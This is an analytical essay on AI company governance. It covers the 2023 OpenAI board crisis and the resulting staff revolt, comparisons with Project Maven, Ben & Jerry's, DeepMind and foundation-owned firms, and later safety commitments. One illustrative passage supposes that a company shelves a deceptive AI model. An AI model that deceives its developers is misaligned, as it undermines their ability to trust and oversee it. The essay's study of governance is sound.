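The investigation, by WilmerHale, blamed a breakdown in trust and not safety concerns. According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons and that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had acted in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond. The most important finding for what followed was that they did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company.

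Much more came out in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Musk lost in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late, so it never reached the merits (Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The testimony is useful because it was given under oath, but no court has decided which witnesses to believe or who was right in 2023.

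McCauley testified that the board had worried about Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Altman said that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

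Sutskever's memo makes it harder to separate trust from safety as clearly as WilmerHale did. In the memo, according to Piedmont Exedra, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". That accusation can be consistent with WilmerHale's finding, because part-time directors learn about safety largely from the chief executive. If they can't believe him, they can't oversee safety either, even when they know of no dangerous product. Without knowledge of such a product, though, the board had no single alarming fact to show the staff.

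Some of the board's evidence was thin. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. Sutskever, whose memo covered the episode, admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through review. He had relied on Murati, who had also supplied most or all of his screenshots, and he had not spoken to the other people the memo named. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

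### A small bargaining model

This model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the board thinks OpenAI is worth 100 to its mission under a new chief executive and 60 if Altman returns. Suppose also that the company loses value in proportion to the staff who leave. If a share $q$ leaves, refusing to reinstate Altman is worth $100(1-q)$. That is more than 60 only if fewer than 40% leave, or about 308 of 770 people.

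About 95% had signed, but signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs. The right decision depends on how many meant it:

| Signatories who would really leave | Share of all staff lost | Value of holding firm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 5 | Take Altman back (60) |
| Half | 47.5% | 52.5 | Take Altman back (60) |
| A third | 31.7% | 68.3 | Hold firm |

Giving in and holding out are equally good for the board if 42% of the signatories would actually leave. A 50% chance that all of them leave has the same expected loss as half of them certainly leaving, so even a board that thought the letter had a 50% chance of being a bluff should have given in.

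The 40% threshold isn't fixed. Let $V$ be the company's value under a new chief executive and $R$ its value under the returned one. Let $k$ measure how hard the staff are to replace, so that losing a tenth of them costs a tenth of the value when $k$ is 1 and only a twentieth when $k$ is 0.5. Finally, let $h$ be the harm to the mission if the whole staff left and rebuilt the same technology somewhere with weaker oversight. The board should hold firm as long as the share who leave stays below

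$$q^* = \frac{V-R}{kV+h}$$

With $V=100$, $R=60$, $k=1$ and $h=0$, this is the original 40%. If the staff were half as hard to replace, the board could lose up to 80% of them without having to reverse its decision. The first condition for a successful staff revolt is therefore that the staff are hard to replace. OpenAI's staff met this condition because few people anywhere knew how to build its models.

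The second condition is a ready outside option, which Microsoft's offer supplied. Toner testified that the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). In the model, this means more of the signatories would actually leave. The offer also raised $h$, because the staff would continue the same work inside a company with no duty to OpenAI's mission. With $h=50$, the threshold falls from 40% to 27%, so the board should give in even if only a third of the signatories would leave.

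The signatories accused the board of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever testified that Toner had said something to that effect. This position could make sense for a charity that exists to benefit humanity, because closing a dangerous company might do more good than running it. But that would work only if the employees and their knowledge dispersed. Once Microsoft had offered to hire all the employees, their work could continue even if the board destroyed OpenAI.

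The third and fourth conditions, pay tied to the company's value and easy coordination, come from the employees' side. Take an employee whose OpenAI shares would be worth $2 million under the new chief executive if everyone stayed. The shares lose value as colleagues go. If leaving is worth $u$, the employee does better financially by leaving when

$$2(1-q) < u$$

with both amounts in millions. If another job offers only $200,000 towards the lost shares, the employee leaves only when more than 90% of colleagues are going. If a new employer makes up half the shares, the figure is 50%. If it makes up all of them, as Microsoft's $25 billion estimate assumed, the employee loses nothing by going and has reason to leave as soon as anyone else does.

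Shares usually tie employees to a company, because leaving means giving up whatever hasn't vested, but they also give employees a strong interest in who runs it. Microsoft was offering to remove the financial cost of leaving, and employees still had that interest. The signatories may not have known how generous Microsoft would be, since the letter mentions only jobs.

Coordination matters because whether it makes sense for an employee to stay or leave depends on what they expect their colleagues to do. A public list of names can reverse those expectations across a whole company in a day. The directors also heard reports that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup".

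That leaves the fifth condition, a board that doesn't explain itself. Employees who hear no reason for a dismissal have to guess at one, and they know the chief executive much better than they know the directors.

A revolt can succeed without all five. In 2014 Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England, removed its president, Arthur T. Demoulas. Employees and customers protested for weeks, and he got his job back. Supermarket staff are easier to replace than AI researchers, but replacing them quickly is hard when customers are protesting too.

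### What the board could have changed

By that Friday, the directors could not change how scarce their researchers were or how easily those researchers could organise, but they had some influence over the other factors.

The directors had the most control over how they explained the decision. Before the vote, they had a reason to keep it secret because they thought Altman would block them if he found out, but that reason no longer applied after noon on Friday. Publishing the evidence might still have exposed Murati as its main source and invited a lawsuit, but the directors could have given executives a few specific examples in private. Even Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman and who had serious complaints about him, wanted him back. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

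But a better explanation might not have been enough. It would have had to persuade more than half of the staff to stay to bring departures down from 95% to below 40%.

The directors could also have prepared a successor. Murati had less than a day's notice, and Shear arrived in the middle of the crisis. A willing and credible replacement would have raised $V$, the value of the company without Altman. At $V=120$, the board could have kept to its decision even if half the staff had left.

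It is less clear that talking to Microsoft first would have helped. Nadella said that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that he mainly feared the team would go to a competitor. If the board had given him a day's warning and a clear reason, he might have waited before making an open offer, but he might also have warned Altman. The directors would have risked less by waiting for the share sale to close, or by promising at once to protect it, so that employees didn't have to choose between the board's decision and their own savings.

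OpenAI's reforms in March 2024 included a whistleblower hotline, a stricter conflict of interest policy and new board committees. These should help directors learn about problems earlier and build a better case, but they do little about the staff's power to leave. The financial stakes have also grown, with OpenAI's valuation reaching $852 billion by the time of the trial, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale.

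### When Google's staff opposed a profitable contract

Employees at OpenAI pressed for an outcome that was also good for their shares, but five years earlier Google employees had pressed for one that went against their financial interest. Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw and to promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned. That June, Diane Greene, whom Microsoft later rejected for OpenAI's board, told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Days later, the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

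About 5% of Google's roughly 85,000 employees signed, compared with 95% at OpenAI. That was enough because Google had little to lose by agreeing. Internal emails obtained by journalists at the time suggested the work might eventually bring in $250 million a year, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $110 billion. If revenue is a fair guide to value, the contract was worth about 0.2% of the company. By the same arithmetic as before, giving up the contract was cheaper than keeping it if Google expected to lose more than about 200 employees over it.

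Other contractors continued Maven, so the Pentagon got the technology anyway, and Google's restraint didn't last. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests over a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. That December the Pentagon launched an AI platform for its staff, and the first model on it was Google's Gemini.

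By then military work had become much more valuable and Google's competitors were doing it too, so Google gave up more by refusing and employees who objected had fewer places to go. The pledge was a company policy that management could delete without anyone else's vote. Staff pressure can stop a particular contract, but keeping the company out of such work for years requires either the same pressure each time or a rule that management can't change alone.

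### Did money defeat the mission?

Many people concluded in 2023 that money had decided the outcome. The day after the settlement, Fortune (2023) wrote, "Looks like the money won." A good deal of evidence supports this. The three outside directors owned no OpenAI shares. Sutskever had $4 billion of vested shares when the board dismissed Altman, according to TechYes (2026), and he was the only one of the four to sign the employees' letter. Employees were about to sell shares, and Microsoft, which had its own commercial reasons for wanting the team together, had offered to hire them all. When asked at the trial why none of the directors he suggested came from a safety background, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

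On the other reading, the staff cared about the mission and thought the board was wrecking it. The letter, which InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes, supports this on its face. Its signatories wrote that OpenAI's leadership had proposed the directors' resignation as the path that "would best serve our mission". But employees who wanted money could have written the same thing, so the letter alone is weak evidence.

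Rosie Campbell's testimony is better evidence. Campbell worked on preparing the world for very powerful AI, and Musk's lawyers called her as a witness against OpenAI. According to a trial report on SarkariForms, she said she had signed the employees' letter only because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She wanted Altman back because she thought the alternative was worse for the mission, which matches the model with a large $h$.

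Sutskever's change of mind is harder to explain by greed, because he had voted for the dismissal with billions of dollars at stake. He testified that he wasn't worried about losing his shares and that he reversed himself because he feared the company would be destroyed. "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," he told the court, according to ABC7 News.

Each reading can be true of different people, and often both are true of the same person. Nobody can tell from a list of names how many people had each motive, particularly since an employee who refused to sign would have stood out once 700 colleagues had signed. Money made the threat strong, because far fewer people could have afforded to act on it without Microsoft's offer and its promise to match their shares. Employees who cared about safety didn't resist because the board's silence left them with no evidence that the dismissal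 served the mission, and they could see that it might break up the company.

In 2025, twelve former employees, including Campbell, supported Musk's case against OpenAI in a court filing. According to Fortune (2025), one said that the restructuring plan had strengthened a belief that OpenAI had used its charter and mission "all along as a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public". That statement came more than a year after the staff letter, so it can't show what most of the signatories believed at the time. But it suggests that a shared mission gave OpenAI's staff less common ground than the 95% figure implied.

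### Giving employees a formal vote

In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, three corporate governance lawyers compare the revolt to "informal unionization without the actual union". The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, proposes making that kind of power official by giving AI companies two chambers, one representing investors and the other workers. Together they would elect the top managers, and the workers' chamber could veto the company's main strategic decisions.

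Ferreras starts from the objection that regulators know less than developers and risk being captured by them, and concludes that the workers, who know most, should share the power to decide. She thinks whistleblower protection isn't enough because it lets workers raise an alarm but gives them no say over what happens next. She points to Germany, where workers in large companies elect half of the supervisory board. Even there, the shareholders' side chooses the chair, who breaks ties, whereas shareholders could not overrule the workers' chamber she proposes.

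In 2023 this would have replaced the OpenAI employees' threat to quit with a vote. The directors could not have installed a new chief executive without the workers' agreement, so they would have had to present their evidence to the workers' representatives or drop the plan. That would probably have prevented the chaos, but it would probably also have kept Altman in office. Future boards would find it harder to remove a popular chief executive who misled them.

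The proposal assumes that investors want profit and workers will restrain them. OpenAI was nearly the reverse, because its board owned no shares and its employees owned a great many. A workers' chamber there might have voted much as investors would. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's Class E stock, which gives employees other than the co-founders a vote on a few matters. Project Maven raises a different problem. The employees who stopped it succeeded by being hard to ignore, but they were about 5% of the company and might well have lost a vote.

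Better design could fix some of these problems. A secret ballot, unlike a public letter, would let employees disagree with a popular leader without their colleagues knowing. Workers' representatives could have access to test results and a veto over releases, but no power to protect a chief executive from dismissal. This would give employees a say where they know more than the board does. Whether it worked would still depend on how they weighed a dangerous test result against the value of their own shares.

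## When investors and parent companies can overrule a board

OpenAI's employees prevailed over its board in 2023 by threatening to leave, backed by a job offer from Microsoft. Investors and parent companies can often overrule a board without anyone threatening to leave. They can use their votes and contracts, withhold money or computing power that the company will soon need, or, if they own the company outright, use their rights as owners. A charter that protects directors from one of these kinds of pressure may not protect them from the others.

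### Votes, money and ownership

An investor can overrule a board only as far as its votes and contracts allow. An investor with most of the votes can replace the directors, and one with fewer can bargain in advance for a veto over particular decisions. Before Anthropic listed its shares, its charter allowed for a veto of this kind. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that some decisions could require the approval of either a director chosen by preferred shareholders or at least 61% of the board. A private agreement with investors listed those decisions. Anthropic's trust chose four of the seven directors, or 57%. Those four could block anything that needed a majority, but they might not have been able to approve a major decision on their own.

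Courts can add to investors' rights or limit them. When the directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must seek the best price for shareholders. In 2026 a Delaware judge held for the first time that this duty does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026). The ruling would give OpenAI's or Anthropic's directors more freedom, if they ever agreed to a sale, to choose a lower bidder who would protect the mission.

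Investors can put pressure on a company even when they have no right to make its decisions. Those who back young companies usually pay in stages and choose before each one whether to continue, which protects them from putting more money into a failing business. Gad Weiss, a legal scholar whose work Fried and Reiter cite, notes that venture capitalists can also use this staged financing to press a company to give safety a lower priority. Large technology companies that supply or fund a startup can apply similar pressure for their own purposes.

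Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a month more than it earns and investors promise it $20 billion. If they pay at once, it can operate for 20 months without asking anybody for more. If they pay $5 billion now and the rest in later stages, it has five months. Let $C$ be the cash in hand, $s$ the monthly shortfall and $m$ the number of months needed to find another backer. The board can safely refuse an investor's demand only if

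$$\frac{C}{s} > m$$

If finding a new backer takes six months, the board with $20 billion on hand can refuse an investor's demand that the board with $5 billion would have to accept, even though their charters and the sums promised are identical. The investor may not have to threaten to withhold money, because the directors can do this calculation themselves.

The same reasoning applies to computing power, but $m$ is probably larger, because a new supplier needs spare chips and a data centre to put them in, and the developer's engineers have to move their work to the new system. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, so OpenAI could not have replaced it quickly.

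A parent company that owns all of a subsidiary has the most direct power over its board. It can normally elect the directors, appoint the chief executive and sell the subsidiary's property. The directors can resist only if the parent has given up some of those rights by contract and the directors can enforce it. Unilever, the consumer goods company, gave up an unusual number of these rights when it bought Ben & Jerry's.

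### What Unilever gave up to buy Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. By 1999 its shares had fallen almost 50% from their peak, and several companies wanted to buy it. The Independent reported that the board rejected a buyout backed by Cohen and Anita Roddick, founder of The Body Shop, which allowed Unilever to offer $43.60 a share. Unilever had told its chief counsel to work with Ben & Jerry's on a governance structure that would set its bid apart from the others, according to a court filing published by the Ben & Jerry's Foundation (2026), the company's charitable arm.

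Under the agreement, Ben & Jerry's had a board of 11. Unilever filled two seats, one of them with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine and chose their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing. They had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the integrity of its brand. According to the agreement, as quoted in slides from ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based investors, the board could block the chief executive's actions on new products, product standards, marketing and trademark licensing.

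Unilever kept control of finance and operations. It also appointed the chief executive, who controlled the staff, and retained every power that the documents did not expressly give the board. Food Online (2000) reported that, to protect the mission, two directors could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it broke the agreement.

For 20 years the two sides settled their disagreements in private. The directors approved flavours that supported progressive causes. By their own account, they also stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after the chief executive proposed it in 2008. The directors sometimes considered suing, but none of these disputes threatened Unilever's wider business.

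### The decision to stop sales in Israeli settlements

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in the territories it occupied. Activists began pressing the board to end sales in those territories around 2014. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a human rights nonprofit, became chair in 2018, and two years later the board told management to plan a withdrawal from the settlements.

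On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that selling ice cream in the occupied territories was "inconsistent with our values" and that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The company also said it would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had included that statement against the directors' wishes, and they publicly disowned it the same day.

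The sentence mattered because Israeli law bars a company from refusing customers based on where they live, so leaving the settlements would probably have meant leaving Israel altogether. The directors had a right to block some of the chief executive's actions, but the chief executive's staff ran the website.

Fried and Reiter argue that the directors exceeded their powers. The historical mission concerned matters such as sustainable farming and charity, and the company's articles called it "nonpartisan". But the agreement allowed the mission to evolve and gave the directors a say over licensing. In 2021 Unilever said it had "always recognised the right of the brand and its independent Board" to decide on social missions, according to a filing in *Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc v Unilever PLC et al* (2025). Fried and Reiter disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked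 to one of the disputes they discuss, which is a reason to treat their view of the directors with some care.

### What the decision cost Unilever

Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, cutting its market value by $20 billion to $26 billion, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). The initial loss of almost $10 billion alone was far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

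The decision on Israel can't explain all of that. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, when rising commodity prices were reducing its margins. Its chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, but by then he had also failed in a takeover bid, and an activist investor, Nelson Peltz, had joined the board.

The losses that clearly came from the decision were smaller. Several American states have laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel, and their pension funds sold almost $1 billion of Unilever's securities. That was less than 1% of the company's value of about $150 billion, and Unilever lost no cash because the securities were sold to other investors. Unilever also faced lawsuits in two countries, an investigation by Israel's competition authority and criticism from US senators.

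Whatever the true total, Unilever bore nearly all the cost of the independent directors' decision. The directors were largely shielded from it, as mission guardians are meant to be, but bearing the cost gave Unilever a strong reason to look for a way around them.

### How Unilever got around the directors

Zinger had sued over the end of his licence. In June 2022, when the licence had six months left to run, Unilever settled by giving him the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the territories, including rights to the name in Hebrew and Arabic but not in English. This let him keep selling the ice cream for as long as he liked.

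The directors had not consented to the transfer. In their *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022), they relied on their primary responsibility for safeguarding the brand, while Unilever relied on its control of finance and operations. A judge refused to freeze the transfer, and the two sides settled that December without a ruling on whose authority took priority.

The directors did get spending commitments from Unilever worth at least $25 million. In the settlement, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights groups, which Mittal would select subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Under a later amendment, it also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grew them. But Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again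 over money they said Unilever owed and political statements they said it had blocked. Unilever denied censoring them.

Fried and Reiter call the episode "double trouble" because the directors harmed investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted. They are right that the decision backfired on sales in Israel. It is less clear that the directors misused their powers, since they could have understood the mission correctly and still lost because they misjudged a stronger owner.

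Unilever then left the dispute by spinning off its ice cream brands, a plan it had announced in March 2024. In December 2025 the brands became a separate listed company, Magnum. Unilever kept a stake of just under 20%, according to Inklebarger (2026), in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*. The separation protects Unilever from most of the cost of anything the Ben & Jerry's board does in future.

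During the spin-off, Ben & Jerry's new owner limited independent directors to nine years of service, counting years already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that by January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, leaving two with links to the parent company. Under the 2000 agreement, the owner could not dismiss independent directors unless their colleagues requested it, but changing who was eligible to serve had much the same effect.

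The directors challenged the change in court. In August 2026 federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Castel held that the independent directors had no right under the agreement to sue on the company's behalf. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the 2000 report that two directors had a right to sue at Unilever's expense, unless the right was theirs alone. The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments.

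Five days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly and was undermining the independence of its social mission. A spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Magnum has also accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), and Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

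The directors could veto what the chief executive did with the brand, but they did not own the trademarks or control the staff or the bank account. They could make a decision public and expensive to reverse. That was enough to protect a factory in Vermont, but not to resist a parent company that believed it was losing billions.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent of Google

When DeepMind's founders sold their London AI laboratory to Google in 2014, they also asked for protection, and Google agreed to create an ethics board to oversee how it used the technology. The public never learned who sat on the board. Hodson was still asking who was in charge in *DeepMind and Google*, a later profile of co-founder Demis Hassabis.

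The founders spent years trying to get a stronger arrangement. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they wanted an independent legal structure for DeepMind, possibly one that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff that Google had ended the talks. Instead, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

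The Journal's account relied on unnamed people who knew about the negotiations, so Google's reasons for refusing are uncertain. It was able to refuse because it owned DeepMind and paid for its research. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and that year a Google company waived about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. To become independent, DeepMind would have needed a new source of money and computing power on that scale, while Google only had to keep the existing arrangement.

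DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold to Google, when they could still have refused or looked for another buyer. They obtained a promise of an ethics board but, as far as outsiders know, no right to choose directors or to leave with the technology. Ben & Jerry's got far more in writing when Unilever bought it in 2000. Both parent companies eventually prevailed, but Google only had to stop negotiating, while Unilever needed a legal settlement, a spin-off and several years in court.

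Hassabis kept some influence. In 2023 Google merged its other main AI laboratory into DeepMind and put him in charge of the combined lab, which gave him effective authority over much more of Google's AI research. He holds that authority only as long as Google wants him to.

### The bargaining over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's investors started from a much weaker legal position than Unilever or Google. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019, its nonprofit controlled the business, and investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of what they invested. Anything above that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

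A cap on returns costs investors more as a company grows. If an investor puts in $1 billion with a cap of ten times the investment, and the stake would otherwise become worth $50 billion, the cap costs the investor $40 billion. An investor who expects the stake to be worth no more than $10 billion expects to lose nothing to the cap. New investors therefore had more reason to object as OpenAI became more successful.

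In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. News reports at the time said that the investors could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In December OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation without a profit cap. The nonprofit would become a "significant" shareholder but would no longer control the business.

OpenAI's next funding round set an earlier deadline for restructuring. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, the largest round OpenAI had ever attempted, but the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. SoftBank wanted the capped-profit company replaced by one without a cap, and Fried and Reiter think this demand was at least part of the reason for the restructuring plan. SoftBank had no vote that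 could abolish the cap, but it used staged financing to press for the change.

But OpenAI could not satisfy investors by itself. Its nonprofit was a charity incorporated in Delaware with major operations in California, so both states' attorneys general had a say in any changes to its control of the business. In May 2025, after discussions with them and with civic leaders, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general allowed the revised plan to go ahead in October, two months before SoftBank's deadline.

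The original plan would have removed both the profit cap and the nonprofit's power to choose the company's directors. In the final deal, investors got rid of the cap, but the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept that power. The attorneys general also secured a rule that the 2019 structure had not spelled out. Under the company's charter, directors deciding safety and security issues "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

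Other shareholders received a small check on the board. Holders of two-thirds of the shares not owned by the foundation can together remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period. But the foundation can immediately fill those seats with people it chooses, so the power mostly lets shareholders express disapproval.

The attorneys general did well partly because they could wait. Refusing would have cost them no money, while OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion. They were also asking for something SoftBank did not much need, since it could accept a nonprofit that chose the directors as long as profits were uncapped. If SoftBank had insisted on removing the nonprofit, the officials would have had to choose between giving way and being blamed for damaging a major Californian employer.

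They only partly succeeded. The public gave up a claim on any profits above the cap in return for a 26% stake and a right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. Whether that was a fair exchange depends on how large OpenAI becomes, since the old claim would have been worth most if AI transforms the economy. Fried and Reiter also doubt that the attorneys general will have the will, resources or political influence to police the agreement for decades. An official can more easily withhold approval of one large transaction than notice a board gradually becoming less careful.

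### Foundations that keep control

In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation had enough votes to overrule the board of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. It held about 77% of the votes, though only 28% of the shares by value. The company's shares had lost more than half their value in a year as competitors took customers for weight-loss drugs. The foundation wanted to replace much of the board quickly, but the board preferred a slower change.

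On 21 October Novo Nordisk announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors would leave. In November shareholders elected the candidates proposed by the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company. Unlike at OpenAI, employees did not revolt, and no investor could outvote the foundation.

This shows that a foundation can use its formal authority and win, but it is weak evidence about whether a foundation could win if it wanted to give up profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation acted because it thought the board had responded too slowly to competition, and other shareholders also wanted the business to recover. Fried and Reiter explain why the foundation's interests usually match those of other shareholders. The foundation's purposes include providing a stable basis for the company's business and funding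 medical research, hospital work and humanitarian causes, and it needs the company's dividends to pay for nearly all of this.

The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, has a similar arrangement. A charitable trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the votes and chooses the directors. Its trustees must look after the school's financial interests, so they would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other causes ahead of profit. The trustees may still accept a lower return to avoid disruption or to hold on to a familiar company, but the trust's mission doesn't require Hershey to limit its sales.

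OpenAI's mission could require it to sell less AI. Its foundation benefits from profits, as Novo Nordisk's does, but is also supposed to stop profitable products that endanger people. Fried and Reiter therefore think the Danish and Hershey examples should give investors little comfort. The examples should also give little comfort to people who want OpenAI to be safe. A century of stable foundation ownership would show that foundations can keep control of a company, but not that they will use that control when doing so reduces their own income.

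Hershey also shows that a public official who can enforce an organization's mission can instead enforce a different one that voters prefer. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell their controlling stake so that the school's money would not depend on one company, and the shares rose by about a quarter. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because it might harm the local community. The trustees gave up after a judge issued a temporary order. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale had destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. The attorney general may have protected the town, but the trust existed to support the school.

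### Which conditions decide the outcome

| | Who controlled the disputed asset | Who could wait longer | Did a public authority step in? | Conflict between mission and profit | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Unilever, then Magnum | The parent | Not for the mission | Sharp after 2021 | The parent |
| DeepMind | Google | Google | No | Potentially sharp | Google |
| OpenAI's restructuring | The nonprofit | The attorneys general | Yes | Sharp | Investors on profits, the nonprofit on control |
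| Novo Nordisk | The foundation, through its votes | The foundation | No | Slight | The foundation |
| Hershey's proposed sale | The trust | The attorney general | Yes | Slight | The attorney general |

Ownership is the best guide to who won in these cases, but it was not always enough. OpenAI's nonprofit already controlled the business in 2024 and still came close to giving up that control, because the business needed money that investors would provide only on their terms. Control fully protects a mission only if the controller can also fund the business. A trust holds all the voting shares of Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, and a nonprofit holds the rest, so there are no outside investors to object. A frontier developer that needs tens of billions of dollars can't easily copy this structure.

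A public authority changed the result in both cases where one stepped in, acting against the people who ran the charity as well as against investors. An outside enforcer can therefore protect the mission when its guardians are tempted to give in, but can also endanger it if the official has other aims. No public authority stepped in for Ben & Jerry's, whose directors had to rely on a private contract and could not establish a general right to sue under it.

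How much a company's mission conflicts with its profits affects whether its board and owners will have a serious fight. The Ben & Jerry's board operated for 20 years under documents that later failed to protect it. The weakness stayed hidden because, until 2021, the board's decisions cost Unilever little enough to accept. Outsiders can therefore learn little about a guardian's strength from a quiet record, which is mostly what OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust have so far.

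Five well-known cases can't establish how much each condition matters, and several of the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a parent that owns everything can usually also wait. But the cases suggest what directors should secure in advance. For an AI company, the equivalent of the Ben & Jerry's trademark is the trained model and the computers that run it. If an investor or parent can lawfully move the model to another company, a board's right to block its release may be as ineffective as the Ben & Jerry's directors' right to block a licence. A board that controls the model, holds more than a year's cash and has a second supplier of computing power could refuse a demand that would defeat a board with only a veto.

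## Whether a shared purpose lasts as AI companies grow

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop developing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough, a promise that had helped build its reputation. In November it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no law required it to. The two decisions seem to give conflicting evidence about whether a shared purpose can survive growth and competition.

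### What would count for and against

A company that is losing its purpose is likely to weaken its promises as they become expensive to keep, without replacing them with anything as strong. A change of wording isn't enough to show that the purpose is fading, because companies also revise rules that didn't work. If the purpose is lasting, the company will probably sometimes give up money, or a lead over competitors, when nobody forces it to.

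A company with no sense of mission might make the same sacrifice to protect its reputation or head off regulation. So the value of a costly decision as evidence depends on how likely such a company was to make it. Let $M$ be the claim that a mission drives the company and $A$ the action it took. Then

$$\frac{P(M\mid A)}{P(\text{not }M\mid A)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(A\mid M)}{P(A\mid \text{not }M)}$$

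Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is mission-driven and a 50% chance that it cares only about its image, then sees it shelve a deceptive model. If a mission-driven company would do this nine times in ten and an image-conscious one six times in ten, the observer's confidence that the company is mission-driven should rise to 60%. If the image-conscious company would do it only one time in ten, that confidence should rise to 90%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the best evidence is a sacrifice that neither customers nor officials were likely to reward.

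### Three promises, before and after

| | Earlier commitment | What changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To pause if its safeguards fell behind its models | Dropped in February 2026 | Its existing safeguards, regular risk reports and non-binding public goals |
| OpenAI | A mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", without needing a financial return | Both phrases gone from the mission line of the tax return signed in November 2025 | A charter rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions |
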